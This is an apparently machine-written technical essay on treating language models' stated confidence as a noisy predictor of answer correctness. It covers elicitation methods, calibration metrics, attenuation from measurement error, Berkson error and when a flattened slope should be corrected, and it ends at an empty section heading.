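# Stated confidence as a noisy predictor of a language model's accuracy: measurement error, attenuation and its limits

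## What is being predicted from what?

Stated confidence is the probability or rating that a language model gives, in words or numbers, for its own answer being correct. Researchers collect it to learn whether the model reports low confidence when its answers are doubtful. They ask the model a set of questions, record an answer and a confidence for each, grade the answers as right or wrong, and measure how well the stated confidence predicts the grades.

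The model's stated confidence is the predictor, and the grade its answer receives is the outcome. Random error in a predictor flattens the estimated slope, an effect called attenuation. Stated confidence does contain error, but whether attenuation describes the effect of that error well depends on what stated confidence is supposed to measure. Researchers have intended it to measure at least three different things.

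### A question, a report and a grade

Suppose a user asks a model which river runs through Ljubljana and asks for a probability between 0 and 1 that the answer is correct. The model replies "Ljubljanica, 0.9". A grader compares the answer with a reference and marks it right. Four more invented questions give the following record.

| Question | Model's answer | Stated confidence (X) | Correctness (Y) |
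|---|---|---|---|
| River through Ljubljana | Ljubljanica | 0.9 | 1 |
| Chemical symbol for tungsten | W | 0.9 | 1 |
| Largest city in Kazakhstan | Astana | 0.9 | 0 |
| Year of the Treaty of Utrecht | 1713 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Author of *The Master of Ballantrae* | Walter Scott | 0.6 | 0 |

X stands for stated confidence and Y for correctness throughout. The imaginary model in this example has an accuracy (the average of Y) of 0.6, but its average stated confidence is 0.78, so it is overconfident overall.

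Self-assessments of this kind became a standard signal after two papers in 2022. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues had models judge whether their own answers were true. In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to state how confident it was. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) then showed in *Just Ask for Calibration* that chat models could state their confidence on request, without extra training, and that these stated confidences usually matched accuracy better than the models' answer probabilities did.

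### Ways of eliciting a report

The method that needs the least computation is to ask for the model's confidence together with its answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) had the model write its best guess on one line and, on the next, a probability between 0 and 1 that the guess is right. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) includes one prompt with a scale from 0.0 to 1.0 and another with a scale from 0 to 10, both with an instruction to add no explanation. Tian and colleagues also tried asking for several guesses with a probability for each, and kept the guess with the highest probability. On science exam questions, asking for four guesses instead of one cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy for GPT-3.5 from 0.234 to 0.065.

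A researcher can instead collect the answer first and then ask the model to rate it. This takes a second call to the model, but the answer and its grade stay fixed while the researcher repeats or rewords the confidence question. Kadavath's group used a variant called P(True), in which the prompt shows the model a proposed answer and asks whether it is true or false. The researcher then records the probability that the model assigns to the word "True".

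Models can also report confidence in verbal categories. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, showed each model its earlier answer and had it choose among ten ordered classes from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each covering a tenth of the probability scale. Most analyses need these words converted into numbers, and the conversion is part of the measurement. Tian's group took the values for phrases such as "likely" either from a survey of 123 people or from the share of answers given with each phrase that were correct on a separate set of questions. The second method can make the predictor depend on the outcome. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, found that this had happened when they scored their five labels by the accuracy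 observed under each one, and they switched to a fixed conversion.

Ghosh's group also used a format in which the model states no confidence. It could answer, scoring one point if right and minus two if wrong, or pass for zero. If the model's probability of being right is p, answering scores p − 2(1 − p) on average, which is positive only when p exceeds two thirds. If the model follows the incentive, passing therefore amounts to reporting that p is below two thirds.

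The literature often reports two other signals alongside stated confidence, and both measure something different. One is token probability, which researchers can compute without asking the model how confident it is. A language model writes in short units called tokens and assigns a probability to each. Kim and Kang take the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, so that long answers don't score lower just because of their length. Lin and colleagues objected that token probability applies to a particular wording, whereas stated confidence applies to the claim itself. If a claim can be phrased in many ways, each phrasing may have a low probability even when the model is certain of the claim. Token probability also depends on the text before the answer. For the same answers, Kim and Kang measured an average token score of 0.149 after the question alone and 0.732 after the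 prompt that had originally produced them.

The other signal is agreement among repeated answers. The researcher asks the model the same question several more times and counts how often it gives the original answer. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, collected three extra answers per question. For four of the nine errors made by one model, DeepSeek Flash, all three extra answers repeated the original wrong answer. Repeating the confidence question is a different procedure, which tests how stable the model's stated confidence is, and it is the kind of repetition that matters for attenuation.

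*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that token probabilities, stated confidence and behaviour such as hedging are not interchangeable, because a model can do well on one and badly on another.

### Measures of the link

The **regression slope** is the expected change in correctness for each unit of stated confidence:

b = Cov(X, Y) / Var(X)

In the table, two thirds of the answers stated with 0.9 confidence are right, compared with half of those stated with 0.6. Accuracy therefore rises by 0.167 as confidence rises by 0.3, which gives a slope of 0.56. Perfectly calibrated reports have a slope of 1. Because Y takes only two values, many analysts prefer logistic regression, where the slope measures the change in the log-odds of a right answer.

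The **correlation** is the slope after both variables have been put on a common footing:

r = b × SD(X) / SD(Y)

A small correlation between stated confidence and correctness need not mean a flat slope, because the correlation also shrinks when stated confidence hardly varies. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a study of how six frontier models attribute texts to authors by age, gives a correlation of 0.119 for Claude Fable 5 over 324 trials. The model's stated confidence had a standard deviation of only 7 points out of 100. The standard deviation of a right-or-wrong grade cannot exceed 0.5, so the slope could be as high as 0.119 × 0.5 / 0.07, or 0.85, which is not far from the slope of 1 expected under perfect calibration.

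**AUROC** is the probability that a right answer received higher confidence than a wrong one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = Pr(X_right > X_wrong) + ½ Pr(X_right = X_wrong)

The table contains six pairs of a right and a wrong answer, which yield 3.5 points out of 6, or 0.58, where chance is 0.5. On 99 trivia questions, Meyer and colleagues obtained 0.956 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.937 for Claude Sonnet 5 using the confidence each model stated with its answer. Using agreement among repeated answers, they obtained 0.765 and 0.790. These figures are rough because each model made only eight or nine errors.

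**Calibration error** is the average distance between confidence and accuracy. The usual version, expected calibration error or ECE, sorts answers into bins by confidence and compares the two averages in each bin b:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

The ECE for the table is 0.18. Published values are not always directly comparable, because Kim and Kang use ten bins of equal width, while Kadavath's group uses ten bins with equal numbers of predictions. A low ECE can also go with useless reports. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model that always gives its overall accuracy as its confidence has an ECE of zero, even though its reports can't be used to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

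The **Brier score** is the mean squared distance between report and grade, and lower is better:

Brier = (1/n) Σ (X − Y)²

The table gives 0.27. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, scored 15 frontier models this way and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. The score mixes two qualities, which a standard decomposition separates:

Brier = reliability error − resolution + uncertainty

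Reliability error is the squared gap between confidence and accuracy, averaged over the bins. Resolution is the average squared distance between each bin's accuracy and overall accuracy, and so rewards reports that sort answers well. Uncertainty, accuracy times one minus accuracy, depends only on how often the model is right. In the table the sum runs 0.037 − 0.007 + 0.240. (The name is unfortunate. Reliability error is a matter of calibration and has nothing to do with reliability in the sense of λ, the share of variance that is not random error.)

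Ghosh and colleagues applied the decomposition to small Qwen2.5 models on 842 questions, after recalibrating the signals. Stated confidence had a smaller reliability error than agreement among sampled answers (0.002 against 0.008), but agreement had twice the resolution (0.064 against 0.032) and the better Brier score. Choosing a signal by calibration alone would therefore have favored stated confidence, even though it was worse at separating correct answers from incorrect ones.

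Rescaling every report affects these measures differently. Suppose the analyst decides that the hypothetical model's reports are exaggerated and replaces each report X with 0.3 + 0.5X, which changes 0.9 to 0.75 and leaves 0.6 unchanged.

| Measure | Original reports | Rescaled reports |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.56 | 1.11 |
| Correlation | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| AUROC | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| ECE | 0.18 | 0.09 |
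| Brier score | 0.270 | 0.242 |
| Reliability error | 0.037 | 0.008 |
| Resolution | 0.007 | 0.007 |

AUROC stays the same under any transformation that preserves the order of the reports, and so does resolution if the same answers stay binned together. Correlation stays the same only under linear rescaling, so converting probabilities to log-odds, for instance, changes it. Correlation can therefore help distinguish two causes of a flat slope. Reports that are spread too widely can produce the same slope as noisy reports, but random noise also lowers the correlation, while stretching the scale linearly does not.

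### Three candidates for the true value

To say that a report contains error is to compare it with some value that it ought to have had. Classical test theory, the branch of psychology that deals with error in test scores, supplies the most modest candidate, the **true score**. van der Ark, Emons and colleagues (2026), in *Bias and precision in true‐score estimation*, define it as a person's expected score over repeated administrations under identical circumstances. Each observed score is then the true score plus an error:

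X = T + E

The error averages zero by definition, and the variance of X is the variance of T plus the variance of E. Reliability is the share that belongs to T:

λ = Var(T) / Var(X)

With people, the repetitions are imaginary because a person remembers the last test. *Recognize the Value of the Sum Score, Psychometrics’ Greatest Accomplishment* describes the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld's thought experiment, in which someone brainwashes the person between tests to erase that memory. With a language model, a researcher can actually repeat the test by giving it the same prompt in a fresh context a hundred times and averaging the reports.

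However, a true score is specific to a procedure, so a different prompt may have a different true score. For DeepSeek Flash, Meyer and colleagues found that confidence ratings collected after the answer averaged 0.776, although accuracy was 0.909. Ratings given with the answer did not show this shortfall. The researchers concluded that elicitation methods are not interchangeable measurements of one latent quantity. A true score can also be inaccurate. A model that reports 0.95 for every answer has a true score of 0.95 on every question, including those it gets wrong.

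The second candidate is **latent confidence**, the internal signal that stated confidence is supposed to express. There is some evidence that this signal exists. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) intervened on models' internal activations and traced how information reached the stated number. They found that a representation of confidence formed near the answer, was stored at the first position after it, and was later used to produce the number.

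Latent confidence and the true score can differ even without random error. Under greedy decoding, a model always takes the most likely next token, so, small numerical differences aside, it repeats its report exactly. The true score then equals the report, and λ is 1. Kumaran and colleagues used greedy decoding for all but one of the main models in their abstention experiments, and still found that stated confidence and token probability were both lossy readouts of a richer internal state.

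It is also unclear whether the signal concerns correctness. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, compared two accounts of what a confidence report reflects. In the first, the report is a noisy readout of an internal truth signal. In the second, it combines that signal with a separate component, a readiness to stand by the answer. Kumaran used token probability as a stand-in for the truth signal and removed from the reports whatever they shared with it. If the remainder were only noise, it would predict nothing. It predicted whether the model would later commit to its answer or withdraw it (median AUROC 0.64), but it predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49). This favours the second account, at least where token probability is a good stand-in for the truth signal. It was a weaker stand-in in reasoning models, where stated confidence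 separated right from wrong answers better than token probability in four of seven comparisons.

The third candidate is the **actual chance that the answer is right**. Most users want the number to tell them this, but it is the hardest candidate to define, because any one answer is either right or wrong. To get a chance between 0 and 1, the analyst has to choose a class of cases to average over. Kadavath's group used the share of correct answers when the model answers the same question many times, which is a property of the question and not of any one answer. Lin and colleagues averaged within each type of arithmetic problem, and acknowledged that 10 × 10 could then receive a low value because GPT-3 failed at most two-digit multiplication.

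The question of attenuation depends on which target the analyst chooses. For the true score, the question is whether the slope would be steeper if the average of many reports replaced a single one, and repeated prompting can answer it. If the target is latent confidence, repetition reduces only the error that varies between reports; averaging would not remove a commitment component like Kumaran's. The same dispute arose in psychology, where *True scores, latent variables, and constructs* (2002) objected to a proposal to correct correlations for attenuation routinely, on the grounds that the corrected figures are not correlations between the underlying constructs. If the target is the actual chance of a correct answer, correctness rises one for one with that chance, so the slope without error is exactly 1. A slope below 1 then shows that the reports are miscalibrated, and random error is only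 one of the possible causes.

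## How does noise in a predictor flatten a slope?

A model might face two kinds of question in equal numbers, answering one kind correctly 60% of the time and the other 90%. Without error, its stated confidence would be 0.6 for the first kind and 0.9 for the second. Random error raises or lowers the stated confidence on each question by 0.1, with equal probability.

| True value (T) | Error (E) | Report (X) | Accuracy |
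|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 0.6 | +0.1 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 0.9 | +0.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

Without the error, accuracy rises by 0.3 as confidence rises by 0.3, so the slope is 1. With the error, reported confidence ranges from 0.5 to 1.0 while accuracy still ranges from 0.6 to 0.9, and the best-fitting line has a slope of 0.69. Ting (2026), in *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II*, describes the same effect in astronomical data as a horizontal stretch. Noise in the predictor spreads the points sideways without changing their heights, so a line through them is shallower.

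### The derivation

Write the report as the true value plus an error, X = T + E, and let expected correctness rise in a straight line with the true value:

Y = α + βT + U

Here β is the true slope, and U is whatever else determines whether a particular answer is right. If α is 0, β is 1 and T is 0.9, then U is 0.1 for a right answer and −0.9 for a wrong one.

As the number of questions grows, the fitted slope approaches Cov(X, Y) / Var(X). The numerator expands into four terms:

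Cov(X, Y) = β Var(T) + Cov(T, U) + β Cov(T, E) + Cov(E, U)

The textbook result needs the last three to be zero.

- **Cov(T, U)** is zero because the line gives the expected correctness at every true value, so what is left over averages zero at each of them. If the real relationship is curved, β stands for the slope of the best straight line through it, and the covariance is still zero.
- **Cov(T, E)** is zero if the error has nothing to do with the true value. The model must be as likely to overshoot when it is nearly certain as when it is guessing. On a scale that ends at 1 this can't hold exactly, because a true value of 0.98 leaves almost no room for upward error.
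- **Cov(E, U)** is zero if, among answers with the same true value, the error is no higher or lower for wrong answers than for right ones.

The denominator is Var(T) + Var(E) + 2 Cov(T, E), and its last term disappears for the same reason as before. That leaves

slope → β × Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(E)) = λβ

where λ is the reliability of the reports. Since λ is below 1 whenever there is any noise, the fitted slope is closer to zero than the true one.

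Economists call error that meets these conditions classical. Bound, Brown and Mathiowetz (2001), in *Measurement error in survey data*, note that most discussions of measurement error assume the error is classical, and they examine whether that assumption is valid for standard survey variables. Hausman (2001), in *Mismeasured Variables in Econometric Analysis*, nicknamed the flattening the "Iron Law of Econometrics" because estimates are usually smaller than expected. He adds that the result doesn't hold in general when the error is correlated with the true value or with U, although the downward bias often remains.

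Whether these conditions hold for a language model depends on the choice of T. They hold by construction if T is the true score and every repetition concerns the same fixed answer. The errors on each item then average zero over the repetitions while the grade stays the same, so the error is uncorrelated with both the true score and the grade. Attenuation follows exactly, but β is the slope of correctness on the model's average report, and that slope need not be 1. If T is latent confidence or the actual chance of being right, the conditions are empirical claims that could be false. They could also fail for the true score if the model writes a new answer each time, because the report may then rise and fall with the quality of the answer.

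### What changes λ and what does not

Collecting more questions gives a more precise estimate of the flattened slope but does not reduce the flattening. The textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* likewise states that no increase in the number of observations can lessen the gap between an observed and a true correlation.

A more flexible statistical model does not help either. Ting simulated a predictor with known noise and fitted both a straight line and a small neural network to 1,000 training examples. When the noise was as large as the spread of the true values, both models' predictions covered only about half the range they should have. Both followed the theoretical curve for λ across all noise levels. Penalizing large weights in the network, a common remedy for overfitting, left the flattening unchanged.

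Hausman shows that random error added to the outcome Y, unlike noise in the predictor, does not bias the estimated slope, though it does make the estimate less precise. This result does not apply to a right-or-wrong grade, because an error there can only turn one value into the other.

What does change λ is the size of the noise relative to the spread of the true values:

λ = 1 / (1 + (SD(E) / SD(T))²)

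Because the ratio of noise to spread is squared, moderate noise flattens the slope only a little. Ting gives a loss of about 1% when the noise is a tenth of the spread, 10% when it is a third, and 50% when the two are equal.

λ therefore also depends on the set of questions, not just on the language model. Suppose a model's noise always has a standard deviation of 0.10. On a mixed set of questions, where the true values have a standard deviation of 0.15, λ is 0.69. On a benchmark of uniformly difficult questions, where the true values have a standard deviation of only 0.05, the same noise gives a λ of 0.20. A flatter slope on the second set would not be evidence that the model had become worse at judging itself.

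Statistical controls can have a similar effect. Hausman's example is regressions with fixed effects, which compare observations only within the same person or firm and usually remove more of the signal than of the noise. Comparing confidence reports only within topics carries the same risk. If half the variance of T in the mixed set lies between topics, λ falls from 0.69 to 0.53.

λ can be estimated even though T is hidden, by taking two reports on each item. If the reports have independent classical errors, they share only T, so their covariance is Var(T). If the errors also have equal variance, the correlation between the reports is λ.

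### A calibrated model that looks miscalibrated

The example with two kinds of question is convenient for arithmetic, but real true values vary more gradually. Let them now follow a normal distribution with the same mean of 0.75 and the same standard deviation of 0.15. The noise is also normal, with a standard deviation of 0.10. The true slope is 1, and T is exactly the chance that the answer is right, so the model would be perfectly calibrated if it reported T. Then

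λ = 0.0225 / (0.0225 + 0.0100) = 0.69

and the accuracy to expect at a given report is

accuracy = 0.75 + 0.69 × (X − 0.75)

Answers with a stated confidence of 0.95 are right about 89% of the time, and those with a stated confidence of 0.55 about 61%. On a plot of accuracy against confidence, the model would appear overconfident by six percentage points at the top of the scale and underconfident by six at the bottom. Noise alone produces this pattern, and it would raise the expected calibration error from zero to about 0.04.

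Noise flattens the slope because extreme reports partly result from extreme errors. A report of 0.95 may come from a question with a true value of 0.85 and an upward error, or from one with a true value near 1 and a downward error. True values cluster around 0.75, so the first case is much more common, and reports of 0.95 are too high by 0.06 on average. Reports of 0.55 are too low on average for the same reason. At 0.75 the errors cancel, and confidence matches accuracy.

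These figures for particular reports assume a normal distribution, which is an approximation because it puts about 5% of the true values above 1. The slope does not depend on that assumption. It was also 0.69 in the example with two kinds of question, even though reports of 0.5 and 0.7 had the same accuracy and the four points did not lie on a straight line.

### Correlation and AUROC

Charles Spearman published the version of this result for correlations in 1904, when he was a former army officer still training in psychology (Revelle, 2014, *Charles Spearman*). Earlier studies had failed to find a correlation between simple mental tests and ratings of intelligence, and Spearman argued that the low correlations were due more to poor measurement than to a weak underlying relationship. His division of an observed score into a true score and an error became the basis of classical test theory.

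Spearman allowed for noise in both variables:

r_observed = r_true × √(λ_X × λ_Y)

The short proof in *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* assumes that the two errors are uncorrelated with each other and with the true values. The measured values then have the same covariance as the true values, but larger standard deviations.

When correctness is graded without error, λ_Y is 1 and noise multiplies the correlation by the square root of λ. In the running example, the true correlation is 0.35, because even perfectly calibrated probabilities predict single right-or-wrong outcomes loosely. Noise lowers it to 0.29, a 17% drop, while the slope drops by 31%.

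The effect on AUROC is easiest to work out if the reports for right answers and the reports for wrong answers each follow a normal distribution with the same spread. Let d be the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations. Then

AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a value. The √2 appears because AUROC compares two reports, and the difference between them has twice the variance of one.

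Classical noise leaves the averages in place and widens both distributions. If its variance is θ² times the variance within each group, d shrinks by a factor of √(1 + θ²). Rosner, Tworoger and Qiu (2015), in *Correcting AUC for Measurement Error*, credit the exact formula to Faraggi, who derived it for medical tests:

AUROC_observed = Φ(Φ⁻¹(AUROC_true) / √(1 + θ²))

A separation of 1.5 standard deviations gives an AUROC of 0.86. Adding noise whose variance is half the within-group variance reduces the separation to 1.22 and the AUROC to 0.81.

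Noise lowers AUROC less when the two groups are closer together to begin with. In the running example, the right and wrong answers are only about 0.85 standard deviations apart, and noise of the same relative size lowers AUROC from roughly 0.73 to 0.69. Rosner and colleagues found an even smaller loss in data on 1,209 Swiss women, where they tested whether a urine marker of painkiller use could identify abnormal kidney function. The marker's reliability was low, at 0.65 among the women with abnormal results and 0.50 among the others, but correcting for this raised the AUROC only from 0.589 to 0.618.

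Noise can also leave AUROC unchanged. In the example with two kinds of question, an error of 0.1 never raises the stated confidence on a 0.6 question above that on a 0.9 question. The error only breaks ties within each kind at random, which doesn't change AUROC on average, so AUROC is 0.70 with or without it. The slope still falls by 31%. Comparing slopes can therefore suggest that one model's confidence is less informative than another's when both models rank their answers equally well.

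### Why logistic regression behaves a little differently

In logistic regression, the log-odds of a right answer, log(p / (1 − p)), rise linearly with T, so the probability p follows an S-shaped curve.

Noise now flattens the slope in two ways. First, as in the linear case, the true values behind a report far from the mean are, on average, closer to the mean, which multiplies the slope by λ. Second, answers with the same report have a range of true values, and the analyst observes the average of their probabilities of being correct. Averaging over part of an S-shaped curve produces a flatter curve. For example, if half the questions have a probability of 0.80 and half have a probability of 0.99, the average probability is 0.895. The log-odds of that average are 2.1, whereas the average of the two log-odds is 3.0.

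Keogh and White (2014), in *A toolkit for measurement error correction, with a focus on nutritional epidemiology*, give an approximation that includes this second effect. For normally distributed values, it amounts to

logistic slope ≈ λβ / √(1 + 0.35 β² Var(T | X))

where Var(T | X) is the variance of the true values among answers with the same report. In the running example this variance is 0.0069. A logistic curve as steep as the example's line at a probability of 0.75 has a β of 5.3. Noise multiplies that slope by 0.67, hardly different from the 0.69 of the linear case. With a β of 20, where a small change in T separates almost certain failure from almost certain success, the factor drops to 0.49. Keogh and White report that the simple correction by λ has performed well for logistic regression in many circumstances, which fits the small difference in the first calculation.

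If the analyst also converts the reports to log-odds, noise that was equally large everywhere on the probability scale becomes much larger near the top, where many models place most of their reports. An error of 0.04 raises a report of 0.50 by 0.16 on the log-odds scale, but it raises a report of 0.95 by 1.65. Keogh and White warn that when the size of the error depends on the true value, the bias can go in either direction.

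### The general formula

Classical error is only one way in which a report can go wrong. A model may also state confidence that is too high throughout, use only part of the scale, or be most sure of itself when it is mistaken. To cover these cases, let the report be

X = a + bT + E

where a is a constant bias and b stretches or compresses the scale. E still averages zero, but it may now covary with the true value and with U. The steps of the earlier derivation then give

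slope → [β (b Var(T) + Cov(T, E)) + Cov(E, U)] / [b² Var(T) + Var(E) + 2b Cov(T, E)]

Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, state the same result for researchers who use a language model's output as a predictor. The estimated slope is the sum of two parts, the true slope multiplied by the slope of the true value on the output, and the slope of the residual U on the output. They conclude that a model's accuracy guarantees nothing about the bias, because the bias depends on how the model's errors relate to the other variables in the regression. They had five models label financial headlines as good or bad news, using nine prompts for each model. The estimated relationship between the labels and stock returns changed in size, and even in direction, depending on the model and prompt. In a regression with a single predictor, classical error could explain the changes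 in size but not the changes in direction.

The table applies the formula to the running example, where β is 1, and adds the correlation between report and correctness.

| Reports | Slope | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| No error | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| Classical noise, SD 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.29 |
| The same noise, every report 0.10 too high | 0.69 | 0.29 |
| Scale compressed by half, noise 0.05 | 1.38 | 0.29 |
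| Scale compressed by half, noise 0.10 | 0.72 | 0.21 |
| Noise 0.10, reports 0.05 higher on wrong answers | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| Noise 0.10, reports 0.15 higher on wrong answers | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| Noise 0.10, reports 0.05 lower on wrong answers | 0.93 | 0.39 |

**A constant bias** changes the intercept, and with it the calibration error, but it doesn't affect the slope and doesn't appear in the formula. A model that overstates every probability by 0.10 has the same slope as one that doesn't, as long as its reports aren't capped at the top of the scale.

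**A compressed scale** steepens the slope, which counteracts attenuation. If the error is unrelated to T and U, the formula reduces to λβ / b, so the slope exceeds the true one whenever b is smaller than λ. With b = 0.5 and noise of 0.05, the slope is 0.01125 / 0.008125, or about 1.4. These are the running example's noisy reports with every distance from the average halved, so the correlation stays at 0.29.

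How much compression steepens the slope depends on whether the noise shrinks with the scale. If b is 0.5 but the noise stays at 0.10, the slope is 0.72, barely above the 0.69 of the uncompressed reports. At b = 0.3, the slope falls to 0.56 because the noise is much larger than the remaining signal.

**Error that covaries with the true value** has much the same effect as a change in b. If reports tend to be too low when T is high and too high when T is low, Cov(T, E) is negative and the scale is in effect compressed. In the running example, a correlation of −1/3 between error and true value raises the slope from 0.69 to 0.78. The flattening disappears when the error is unrelated to the report instead of the true value (Berkson error). *Bias from Classical and Other Forms of Measurement Error* describes such a case, in which respondents know the limits of their knowledge and report their best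 estimate.

**Differential error** is related to correctness even at a given true value, and it affects the slope through Cov(E, U). Keogh and White give the example of recall bias in medicine, where having a disease affects how patients remember their past habits. For a language model, the harmful case is confidence that is higher on wrong answers than on right ones with the same T, which makes Cov(E, U) negative. A difference of only 0.05, half a standard deviation of the noise, cuts the slope from 0.69 to 0.43. A difference of about 0.14 brings it to zero, and anything larger makes it negative.

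Such small differences matter because a right-or-wrong outcome varies widely around its expected value. In the running example, the variance of U is 0.165, more than seven times the variance of T, so even a weak correlation between E and U can outweigh the signal. A correlation in the opposite direction has just as strong an effect. If reports are 0.05 lower on wrong answers, the slope rises back to 0.93, and if they are 0.10 lower, it reaches 1.14. The "error" then contains information that T lacks about the particular answer, and removing it would make the reports less useful.

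Repeating the confidence question does not reveal which of these cases applies. Keogh and White, whose examples are food diaries, point out that repeated measurements can't identify a constant shift or a change of scale, because every repetition contains the same distortion. Averaging many reports can even move the slope further from its true value. For the model with the compressed scale and noise of 0.05, averaging would remove the noise but leave the compression, so the slope would rise from 1.4 to 2, although the true slope is 1.

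## When should the flattened slope be corrected, and when left alone?

Attenuation is a bias only for an analyst who wants the slope on the true value. The flattened slope is the right one for someone who will see only the stated number, because they need the slope on that number.

### Predicting from the report

A routing system might read a model's stated confidence and decide whether to show the answer to the user or pass the question to a more expensive model. The system never observes the true value T. It needs the expected correctness at each report, which an ordinary regression of correctness on the reports estimates. Rothenhäusler, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2017) point out in *Causal Dantzig* that the smaller coefficient is by definition the best linear prediction from the noisy variable, so a forecaster can ignore attenuation.

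In the running example, the true values have a standard deviation of 0.15 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.10. Dividing the fitted slope of 0.69 by λ restores the true slope of 1, which means taking every report at face value. The corrected line then predicts 95% accuracy for answers with a stated confidence of 0.95, but only 89% of them are right.

The cost shows up in the Brier score. A forecast that starts from the mean and moves with slope s has an expected score of

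0.165 + (1 − s)² Var(T) + s² Var(E)

The first term is the unavoidable randomness of right-or-wrong outcomes. The second is the penalty for responding too little to real differences between questions, and the third is the penalty for responding to noise. Their sum is smallest at s = λ. The score is 0.1875 when the reports are ignored (s = 0), 0.1719 with the flattened slope and 0.1750 with the corrected slope. Correcting the slope therefore loses a fifth of the improvement gained from using the reports.

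Correcting the slope does more visible harm when a decision depends on a threshold. If the system should accept only answers with at least a 90% chance of being right, the flattened line puts the cutoff at a stated confidence of 0.97, and the corrected line puts it at 0.90. About 9% of answers fall between the two cutoffs. A system using the corrected line would accept them, although only 88% are right.

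Statisticians have sometimes confused the two tasks. *Prediction in Measurement Error Models* (2024) notes that some work on prediction with noisy data makes its predictions for cases whose predictors are free of error. It adds that knowing every parameter of the measurement error model is still not enough for prediction. In the running example, with a true slope of 1 and noise of 0.10, the accuracy to expect at a report of 0.95 also depends on how widely the true values vary. It is 89% if their standard deviation is 0.15 and 79% if it is 0.05.

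### Explaining accuracy by the true value

A researcher may instead want to know how closely a model's accuracy follows its latent confidence, perhaps to find out whether a new training method has strengthened the connection. Stated confidence then matters only as a measure of latent confidence. The slope of 0.69 understates the connection by 31%, and the size of the shortfall depends on factors unrelated to the researcher's question, such as how much randomness decoding adds and how varied the benchmark is.

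Rothenhäusler and colleagues distinguish prediction from causal inference, where the flattened slope would understate the effect of changing the true variable. Latent confidence, T, presumably doesn't make an answer right, so the researcher's question isn't causal. But the question is still about T, so the same bias affects it.

The meaning of the corrected slope still depends on the choice of T. Correcting for random error recovers the slope on the true score, or average report. Interpreting this as the slope on latent confidence assumes that the average report follows latent confidence faithfully.

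### When the report is already a best forecast

In 1950 the statistician Joseph Berkson described a kind of error that leaves the slope alone. Suppose an experimenter sets an oven to 200 degrees and the actual temperature varies randomly around that setting. With classical error the reading scatters around the truth, whereas here the truth scatters around the reading:

T = X + V

where V averages zero whatever the value of X. Boe, Shaw and colleagues (2022), in *Issues in Implementing Regression Calibration Analyses*, give an example from occupational health, where researchers assign each worker the average exposure of the worker's group.

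If the report adds no information about correctness beyond what T holds, the covariance of X and Y is β Var(X), and dividing by Var(X) gives β, so the slope is not flattened. The measured variable varies more than the true one under classical error and less under Berkson error (*Bayesian analysis of measurement error models using INLA*, 2013).

A model's stated confidence could plausibly have this kind of error. In *Bias from Classical and Other Forms of Measurement Error*, Hyslop and Imbens describe survey respondents who report their best estimates. When we ask a model for the probability that its answer is correct, we are explicitly asking for such an estimate.

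A variation on the earlier example with two kinds of question shows this. The model still answers one kind correctly 60% of the time and the other 90%, but it now recognizes the kind on only half of the questions. On the rest it reports the average, 0.75.

| Stated confidence | Share of questions | True values | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 25% | all 0.6 | 0.60 |
| 0.75 | 50% | half 0.6, half 0.9 | 0.75 |
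| 0.90 | 25% | all 0.9 | 0.90 |

The slope is exactly 1, the same as for a model that recognizes every question. The missing information instead lowers the correlation from 0.35 to 0.24 and AUROC from 0.70 to 0.65. A slope of 1 is therefore not evidence that the reports are informative.

This model compresses its scale. Its reports average 0.825 on the 90% questions and 0.675 on the 60% questions, so b in the general formula is 0.5. Here λ, the share of the reports' variance that comes from T, is also 0.5, and λβ / b is 1. The best forecast compresses the scale just enough to cancel the flattening.

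When T is the actual chance of being right, Berkson error is the same as calibration. Both require that answers with a stated confidence of 0.8 have an average chance of 0.8 of being right. An analyst can also produce Berkson error deliberately, by replacing each report with the expected true value given that report. In the running example, this changes 0.95 to 0.89 and 0.55 to 0.61, and makes the slope 1. Boe and colleagues explain regression calibration, a common correction method, in these terms.

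Repeated reports can mislead an analyst who uses them to estimate reliability. Suppose the model recognizes the kind of question on a random half of its attempts, so its reports on the same question vary. Each report is still a best forecast, but two reports on the same question correlate at only 0.5. An analyst who takes 0.5 as the reliability and divides the slope by it will raise the slope from 1 to 2. That is the right slope on the true score, since accuracy rises by 0.3 while the average report rises by 0.15, but not on the actual chance of being right. Hyslop and Imbens similarly warn in *Bias from Classical and Other Forms of Measurement Error* that instrumental-variable methods, which can use a second measurement to correct for noise in the first, may introduce bias when the measurements are optimal predictions.

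Berkson error is harmless only when the relationship is a straight line. *Regressions with Berkson errors in covariates* (2013) found that, in an application with a curved relationship, ignoring the error considerably changed the shape of the estimated curve. In logistic regression, the slope is only approximately right. The curvature matters if T is a latent signal with an S-shaped relationship to accuracy, but not if T is the chance of being right, because accuracy is then linear in T.

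### Models trained to give calibrated confidence

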